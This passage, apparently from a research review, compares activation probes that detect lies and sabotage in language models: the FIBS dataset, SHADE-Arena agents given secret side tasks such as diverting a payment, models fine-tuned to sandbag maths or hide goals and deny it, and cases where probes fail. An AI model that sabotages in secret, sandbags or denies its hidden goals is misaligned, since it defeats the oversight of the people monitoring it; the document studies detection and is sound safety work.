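| Gemma 4 31B | 39 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| GLM-5.1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

The scores are balanced accuracies, and the contrast-pair probe follows Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Across all models with an index value, the rank correlation between capability and score ranged from 0.41 to 0.71 for the four detectors in the study, two of which were not probes. The detectors tended to score higher on more capable models, but a single new model could easily go against the trend.

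The follow-up question did not improve detection on these prompted lies: its median was 0.82, against 0.84 for the contrast pairs. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, lowered the median to 0.79. Scores for individual models varied much more. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, scored 0.87 with the original question and 0.73 with the one about honesty.

Both probes did much worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues made 13 of these by fine-tuning two Qwen models. One kind assumes that the user is a woman, uses feminine word forms when translating into French, and denies knowing the user's gender. Another gives wrong answers to maths questions in English but not in other languages, and denies doing so. The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the truth, since a model can also learn to repeat a false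 denial without believing that it is false.

On these lies, the median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for the contrast-pair probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the follow-up probe. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the follow-up probe's advantage was mainly in its threshold. The researchers had set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

When an ordinary Qwen model was given the gender secret in a system prompt instead of through training, the follow-up probe scored an AUROC of at least 0.90, while the contrast-pair probe scored 0.68. So the follow-up question does help detect this kind of lie, and fine-tuning weakened the signal. A language model that read the written reasoning scored a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie, but the selection of lies favoured it.

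### The FIBS dataset and four probe designs

*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) provides the best evidence on how these changes compare, because it varies the training data, the question, the model and the probe design in the same test. A team at the research group FAR.AI assembled a dataset of 163,016 transcripts called Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS). Each transcript's label shows whether the model's last reply contains a statement the model has reason to believe is false. The labels are based on evidence in the transcript or common knowledge, so the same transcripts can train probes for any model.

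About three quarters of the transcripts take a conversation from an existing dataset and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". Another 18% are lies that the team got models to tell through games, instructions or pressure, along with honest counterparts. The rest cover special cases, such as a model misreporting the result of a tool it used. The transcripts come from 28 families, each with at most 8,000. Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the team estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

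With the added questions, the label depends on the earlier answer and the reply together, like the product of two numbers in the earlier example with four points. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and the truth after an honest one, and the reverse holds for "No". A linear probe cannot read this label from the two parts separately. At the last token, it can succeed only if the model has already computed whether its reply is true, which a more capable model is more likely to have done.

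The team trained four designs, all on the same six layers. The sizes are for Qwen3.5-397B:

| Design | What it reads | Learned numbers | AUROC on held-out FIBS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | Last token, with one probe per layer and the scores averaged | 24,582 | 0.925 |
| MLP ensemble | The same, with 256 hidden units per layer | 6.3 million | 0.956 |
| Covariance probe | Every token of the last user and assistant turns, all six layers joined | 3.2 million | 0.997 |
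| Axial probe | The same tokens and layers, through a small transformer | 7.3 million | 0.998 |

For the two ensembles, the AUROC is the mean of the six single-layer probes, which may understate what their averaged scores can do.

The covariance probe is the adaptation of Goodfire's method described in the section on pooling. It first reduces each token's activations to 64 numbers. Unlike the original, it subtracts the mean before computing the covariances. It then takes the matrix square root to reduce the dominance of the largest variances, and extracts 256 learned features. A linear classifier combines these features with the averages of the 64 numbers.

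The axial probe reduces each activation to 256 numbers and passes the results through four blocks. In each block, attention runs first across the tokens in each layer and then across the layers for each token. For 100 tokens and six layers, this takes 6·100² + 100·6² = 63,600 comparisons per block. Attention over all 600 activations at once would take 360,000.

### Catching sabotage by AI agents

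The main test is SHADE-Arena, in which a model works as an agent on an ordinary task. In half of the runs, it also has secret instructions to do something the user did not ask for. In one scenario, the ordinary task is to pay back the user's friends after a holiday, and the secret task includes scheduling a payment to a target account. The team ran nine models through 14 scenarios, with about 700 runs per model. A language-model judge marked the first step that served the secret task, and that step and all later ones counted as positives.

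After each step, the team appended the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the transcript twice, once with "No." as the answer and once with "Yes." The final score is the difference:

score = s("No.") − s("Yes.").

Suppose the probe assigns a score of c + m to a false answer and c − m to a true one, where c depends on the rest of the transcript. After a sabotage step, "No." is false, so its score minus the score for "Yes." is 2m. After an honest step, "Yes." is false and the difference is −2m. Because c cancels, scoring all long coding transcripts too high does not by itself cause false alarms. The ensembles convert each score to a probability before subtracting, so c cancels only approximately for them.

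The question also provides a baseline that needs no probe. This self-report score is the log-probability the model assigns to the admission, "Yes.", minus that of the denial, "No." A model that almost always denies sabotage may still assign the admission a slightly higher probability when it is true than when it is false.

With the full training set, the strongest probe on Qwen3.5-397B reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible messages and actions. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe also caught more sabotage than self-report on the largest model of each of the three families.

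Scores kept rising up to the full 153,000 training rows. Going from 39,000 rows to the full set improved all 12 combinations of four probe designs and three large models, nine of them clearly, but the median gain was only about 0.006. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that a quarter of their data was enough for their all-layer probe. More data may matter more here because the FIBS conversations are so unlike the agents' work. More variety added little once there were enough rows. With the total fixed at 39,000 rows, doubling the number of families from 14 to 28 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

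Larger models mostly gave better results. At a 1% false positive rate, the covariance probe caught 14% of sabotage steps on Qwen3.5-2B and 75% on Qwen3.5-27B, but it did no better on Qwen3.5-397B, at 73%.

On the larger models, the four designs were within 0.05 AUROC of one another, except on Kimi K3. There the covariance and axial probes reached 0.98, compared with 0.94 for the MLP ensemble and 0.89 for the linear one. At a strict threshold the designs differed much more, and no design was best on every model. These are the shares of sabotage steps caught at 1% false positives, for Nvidia's three Nemotron-3 models in order of size and for Kimi K3:

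| Design | Nano | Super | Ultra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear ensemble | 19% | 16% | 46% | 16% |
| MLP ensemble | 23% | 29% | 39% | 31% |
| Covariance probe | 3% | 33% | 29% | 65% |
| Axial probe | 9% | 39% | 30% | 61% |

The linear ensemble was the best design on Ultra and by far the worst on Kimi K3, so whether elaborate probes seemed to help depended on which of the two models was tested.

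### Data, prompt, model and design side by side

*Telling FIBS* gives these effects on SHADE-Arena AUROC when one thing changes at a time:

| What changes | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Training rows, from 39,000 to 153,000 | +0.0005 to +0.026 in 11 of 12 cases; +0.175 for the MLP ensemble on Kimi K3 |
| Families of training data, from 14 to 28, with 39,000 rows | 0.005 at most |
| Wording of the question, small models | Up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.16 on Nemotron-3 Nano |
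| Wording of the question, Qwen3.5 from 9B up | 0.06 at most |
| Keeping the agent's earlier reasoning in the text | −0.13 to −0.17 on Nemotron-3 Nano; less than 0.02 either way on Ultra |
| Model size | From between 0.60 and 0.77 on Nemotron-3 Nano to mostly above 0.90 on the largest models |
| Probe design, larger models except Kimi K3 | 0.05 at most |
| Probe design, Kimi K3 | 0.09 between the linear ensemble and the two designs that read many tokens |

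Moving from a small model to a large one has the biggest consistent effect and makes the wording of the question less important. Among large models, the design can matter at least as much as the wording.

The effect of the prompt's wording also depends on the probe. The team compared the same three wordings in BashArena, a second test with 628 programming and system-administration tasks. On Kimi K3, the covariance and axial probes had AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 with all three wordings, while the two ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.85. The most specific question, which asked about "a hidden side task", raised the linear ensemble's AUROC by up to 0.12. A designer can use such a question only when they know in advance what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

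Each model was tested on its own runs, and the small models behaved differently from the large ones. Qwen3.5-2B started the secret task in only 66 of its 206 usable sabotage runs, while Qwen3.5-397B did so in 349 of 350. The effect of size therefore reflects both how readable a model's activations are and how it carries out a task. The team varied the amount of data only on the three largest models, so it is unknown whether more examples would help with a small one.

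More data helps partly because it means longer training. In that comparison, every probe made one pass through its rows, 32 at a time, so 3,000 rows meant about 94 weight updates and 153,000 meant about 4,800. A linear probe that has not converged will improve with more updates even if the new examples add no information. The team's search over settings suggests that this is a real concern, because the linear probes did best at the highest learning rate tried, with validation loss still falling, and the chosen setting had no weight penalty. The final linear probes made up to six passes, which reduces the problem but does not replace running a penalized logistic regression to convergence.

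Switching from an ensemble to a many-token design changes the tokens, the way of combining layers and the kind of classifier at once. A linear probe on the average of the same tokens would show how much of the 0.09 difference on Kimi K3 comes from reading more text, but the team did not train one. The comparison of questions is also incomplete, because no SHADE-Arena score was measured without a question.

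### Hidden goals and self-report

The team also tested the probes on seven of the lying models that Cooney and colleagues had trained and on one of its own. The task was to separate a model's false denials of its hidden goal from honest denials of goals it did not have. The four probe designs had median AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.91. Self-report, which involves asking the model and reading its output probabilities, had a median of 0.91, so a probe trained on 153,000 transcripts had no median advantage over it. Because self-report takes no training, it should be a baseline, alongside logistic regression, for any probe that uses a follow-up question.

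The model that underperforms at maths was the hardest for all four probe designs, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.64. Adding an example of the model's own deliberate mistakes earlier in the conversation raised the axial probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93, a far larger change than the difference between any two designs.

Design mattered more in a comparison with Cooney and colleagues' "Did you lie?" probe. On the seven shared liars, with the written reasoning left in the text and no added question, the axial probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, against 0.75 for theirs. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS scored between 0.74 and 0.86 at the four deeper layers. The design would account for about half of the gap if the best of those layers is the fair comparison, and for all of it if the worst is. In the first case, the training data, the question and the different test examples would together account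 for up to 0.11. The reasoning in these transcripts states the hidden goal, which may favour a probe that reads every token over one that reads only the last.

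## Testing whether a refined probe is better

The axial probe's lead over the "Did you lie?" probe was hard to attribute because more than the design differed. To credit a gain to a new design, researchers have to keep everything else the same. A fair test runs in this order:

1. Fix the model and the data. Train every probe on the same texts, labels and activations. If the new design reads more tokens or layers, give a linear probe those tokens and layers too.
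2. Tune the linear baseline as hard as the new design. In one comparison by Kramár and colleagues, an attention probe led an undertuned linear probe by 0.17 and a tuned one by 0.03.
3. Choose the layer, the penalty and the design on validation data, before looking at any test result.
4. Test on data of a different kind from the training data.
5. Report recall at a low false-positive rate beside AUROC.
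6. Repeat the training with several random seeds. A converged logistic regression gives the same answer for every seed, so resample its training examples instead.
7. Compare the probes on the same test items, and give a margin of error for the difference between them.

The source of the validation data in step 3 also matters, as von Klinski and colleagues found when they rebuilt a probe for Llama-3.3-70B trained on honest and deceptive instructions. Layer 4 was the earliest layer with the top score on validation examples like the training data, but the probe at that layer later scored 0.645 on lies told in character. The probe at layer 22, which they chose using a separate set of role-play examples, scored 0.862.

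### How large a gain has to be

A measured AUROC depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. Its standard error is the typical distance between the measured value and the value an unlimited test set would give. Hanley and McNeil published a formula for it in 1982, which *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods* applies to gene data. For an AUROC of A with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives,

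SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) estimates the chance that two random positives both outscore one negative, and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) the chance that one positive outscores two negatives.

Take an AUROC of 0.95 with 100 positives and 100 negatives:

1. A² = 0.9025, Q₁ = 0.9048 and Q₂ = 0.9256.
2. The three terms in the brackets are 0.048, 0.224 and 2.291, which add up to 2.56.
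3. SE = √(2.56/10,000) = 0.016.
4. If a second probe has a similar error on a separate test set of the same size, the difference between the two has a standard error of √2 × 0.016 = 0.023.
5. A gain of 0.03 is therefore only 1.3 standard errors.

Two equally good probes would differ by at least that much in nearly one comparison in five. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 1.96 standard errors. Step 4 simplifies a little, because the standard error shrinks as AUROC rises. A gain from 0.92 to 0.95 is 1.2 standard errors and a gain from 0.95 to 0.98 is 1.6, both below the cutoff.

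The formula needs only the AUROC and the two counts. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* tested it on 40 sets of results from drug-design software and found that it agreed closely with a method that uses all the individual scores.

### Why the same test items help

A test set with unusually hard examples lowers the scores of both probes. When both probes face the same examples, much of this shared error cancels in the difference. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference as V₁ + V₂ − 2C, where V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two AUROCs and C is their covariance. If both have a standard error of 0.016 and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard error of the difference is 0.016 × √(2(1 − r)):

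| Correlation between the errors | Standard error of the difference | A gain of 0.03 in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate test sets) | 0.023 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.010 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.007 | 4.2 |

At a correlation of 0.8, separate test sets would need about five times as many examples to give the same precision.

Researchers can estimate the error of the difference without a formula by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new test set from the old one with replacement. The package *pROC* draws 2,000 such sets by default, computes both AUROCs on each, and takes the standard deviation of the differences. Both probes must be evaluated on the same draws, or the error they share won't cancel. If the test set contains several versions of the same question, researchers should draw those versions as a group.

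A test set may be too small to reveal a real difference between two probes, so the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they are equally good. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls two probes equivalent only if the whole 90% bootstrap interval for their difference lies within ±0.01. For one task on the Qwen2.5-7B model, 37 of 70 probes scored within 0.01 of the best, but only nine met this criterion.

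Measuring recall at 1% false positives takes many more negatives than measuring AUROC. With 100 negatives, the threshold depends on the one or two that score highest. One lie-detection dataset that Bajwa and Poesio used has only 27 negatives (honest examples), so the lowest nonzero false-positive rate they could measure on it was 3.7%. They added a second dataset of 742 examples because the first was so small.

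Even with 1,000 negatives, a threshold that flags ten of them could easily have an actual false-positive rate anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. For a probe with Gaussian scores and an AUROC of 0.95, recall would be 37% at the lower rate and 57% at the higher one. A ten-point difference in recall between two probes may therefore come from chance differences in their thresholds.

### Choosing among 100 seeds

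The bootstrap over test items treats each probe as fixed. A probe with hidden layers or attention also depends on its random starting weights, which a number called the seed determines. Kramár and colleagues trained each of their designs for detecting cyberattack requests with 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. These are test losses, meaning the weighted error rates from their main comparison written as fractions:

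| Design | Seed with the median validation loss | Seed with the lowest validation loss | Seed with the lowest test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| MultiMax | 0.076 | 0.054 | 0.029 |
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.029 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

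Across the ten probe designs that Kramár and colleagues tested, choosing the seed on validation data lowered test loss by a median of 0.003 and a mean of 0.008. Moving from the linear mean probe to rolling attention lowered test loss by 0.037 at the median seed, about twelve times the median gain from choosing a seed. They put the ratio at over 13 and advise working on the design first.

That ratio is so high largely because the linear baseline is weak. Rolling attention gained 0.011 over the plain attention probe, which is less than four times the median seed gain and not much more than the mean seed gain.

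The last column shows what can go wrong when researchers choose seeds by their test results. The attention probe with the luckiest seed had a test loss of 0.018, lower than any design achieved with a seed chosen on validation data. Someone who compared that probe with a typical rolling attention probe would have ranked the two designs in the wrong order.

Kramár and colleagues also resampled the seeds to estimate how often one design would beat another if each got 100 tries. Rolling attention beat plain attention more than 99.6% of the time, but it beat AlphaEvolve's final design only 51% of the time. The resampling kept the same test prompts, so these percentages don't account for the error from using a limited test set.

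### The quiver of arrows

A new method compared with a baseline on many datasets will win on some of them by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues designed a test that a lucky method cannot pass so easily. They treat the available methods as arrows in a quiver and measure whether one more arrow helps someone who must choose without seeing the test data:

1. On one dataset, tune every existing method and record its validation AUROC.
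2. Take the method with the highest validation AUROC and record its test AUROC.
3. Add the new method and repeat the first two steps.
4. Subtract the first test AUROC from the second, and average this difference over all datasets.

Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 in validation and 0.92 on the test set, while the new probe scores 0.94 and 0.90. Researchers who select the probe with the highest validation score would choose the new one, so adding it lowers their test score by 0.02. On datasets where the new probe doesn't score higher in validation, adding it changes nothing. If researchers selected by test score instead, adding a method could never lower the result, however bad the method was.

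Kantamneni and colleagues designed this test to evaluate probes on sparse autoencoder features. With plenty of balanced training data, these probes scored best in validation on 14 of 113 datasets, and adding them to the candidates slightly lowered the average test AUROC. With few examples or unbalanced classes, they scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but adding them still didn't improve the average test AUROC.

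The procedure works only if validation results predict test results. When Kantamneni and colleagues corrupted the training labels or shifted the test data, they therefore dropped it and compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression.

The result also depends on which baselines the new probe is compared with. On 60 of the datasets, autoencoder probes that took each feature's maximum over all tokens beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% for autoencoder probes that read only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues added attention probes, which also read all the tokens, to the baselines, the 19.6% fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins had come from reading more tokens, which a probe can do without an autoencoder.

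### High scores for the wrong reason

A probe can pass all these comparisons and still detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. One common check is to shuffle the training labels and retrain. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) did this with probes for whether medical answers are correct. The average AUROC over all layers fell to 0.488, compared with 0.710 to 0.770 for real labels. But the best layer with shuffled labels reached 0.622 in one case, so the layer should be chosen the same way for shuffled labels as for real ones.

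Training a probe on shuffled labels, like Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, shows how much the probe can learn from arbitrary labels. It cannot show whether a probe relies on a misleading feature that correlates with the property in the data, because shuffling removes the labels' correlation with both the feature and the property.

Klein measured reliance on such clues directly. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. A probe for T with the score T + 0.8N gives every positive example at least 1 and every negative example at most 0.8, so its AUROC is 1. But changing only N still moves the score by 0.8.

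Klein trained linear probes to score opinions of service, using reviews in which the opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews that differed only in their opinion of the food. Among the nine probes equivalent to the best on Qwen2.5-7B, changing the food opinion shifted the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. When the food and service opinions were unrelated in the training data, the shift for near-best probes was 2% to 28% of that gap.

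Better probe design also helped, at least where Klein had labels for the clue, but the designer has to know which clue to remove. One probe estimates the direction in which the clue varies and removes that direction from the activations before fitting a logistic regression. In a task that separates surgeons' biographies from nurses', it cut the effect of changing the person's gender from 22% of the gap to 7%, with an equivalent AUROC.

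### Lies told in character

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier truth and lie probes on models playing characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 generated questions for 15 characters, starting from a few that people had written, and one of the researchers checked the 1,486 in the final set. Three models answered each question twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The researchers count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant.

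In the first test, true answers follow the assistant's prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt, so a probe can succeed just by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt. These are AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for five of the earlier probes and the new one:

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared character prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 |
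| Honest and deceptive instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Characters with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 |
| The question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| Statements plus answers that defy an instruction | 0.980 | 0.976 |

After the prompt to play the character, the true answer is less probable than the false one and violates the instruction to stay in character. A probe that relies on either probability or instruction-following therefore ranks the false answer above the true one.

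Both design and data contributed to the new probe's success. It builds on the probe in the first row, which reads the last token of a statement. The largest single gain came from changing that probe to read the marker at the end of the model's turn instead. With the same training statements, this raised its AUROC under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898.

But the change raised AUROC only from 0.070 to 0.164 on the test in which the true answer uses the wrong brackets. Adding training questions with an instruction such as "always answer with No" when the right answer is "Yes" raised that score to 1.000 and the AUROC under the shared prompt to about 0.98.

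A more flexible classifier would probably not have removed the need for those questions, since it could use the same misleading clue. The new probe passes the bracket test partly because its training data targeted that fault. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three tests for known clues but only 0.171 under the shared prompt, so there must be other clues that have not been identified.

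### When two labels always agree

In some training sets, no classifier can separate the intended property from another one. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret number, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the number and a rival the opposite. With allies, the required answer is always the true number, so training a probe for the truth on these examples is the same computation as training one for the required answer.

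On rival examples, the true answer and the required answer are always opposite, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe trained only on ally examples then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival examples at the last layer, which means its AUROC for the required answer was 0.994. A probe trained on both kinds of example scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

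The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels. But more ally examples could not have shown which of the two labels was intended.

In the models where the ally-trained probe failed at the last layer, it reached 1.000 on rival examples at some earlier layers. But a designer with only ally examples has no sound way to find those layers. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, two probes trained under different prompts were both 100% accurate on held-out ally examples but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival examples. Choosing the right probe required labelled examples of deception, and a designer who has those can train on them.

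The successful probe may simply be reading a copy of the number from the prompt. When Gemma-2-9B had to work out the number from a comparison, a probe trained on both kinds of example stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. The model was following instructions to deceive and had not been trained to do so.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a similar limit on probe design, using more realistic lies. It trains probes on role-play scenarios and tests them on insider trading and deliberate underperformance. When restricted to some sets of 8 to 15 principal components of the training activations, these probes nearly match probes trained on the target data. But the search for those sets used labels from the target data, and ranking components by a probe's weights gave no improvement over using the full activation.

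### Removing the evidence from the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and bias. The text often reveals these behaviours, for example through instructions in the system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Removing the revealing text lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The paper also tests probes on models trained to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered text, and 0.51 for underperformance, compared with 0.89.

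These drops have at least two possible causes. The probes may have learned the clues in the text and missed a weaker signal in the activations, in which case better training data could help. Or the activations may contain no signal that a linear probe can read at those tokens and layers, in which case a different design might help but more data for the same probe would not. Training a tuned linear probe on the silent models' own outputs and testing it on held-out ones would help separate these explanations. The original training data was the problem if this probe scores well, and the probe design was the problem if it fails but a nonlinear or multi-layer probe succeeds on the same examples.
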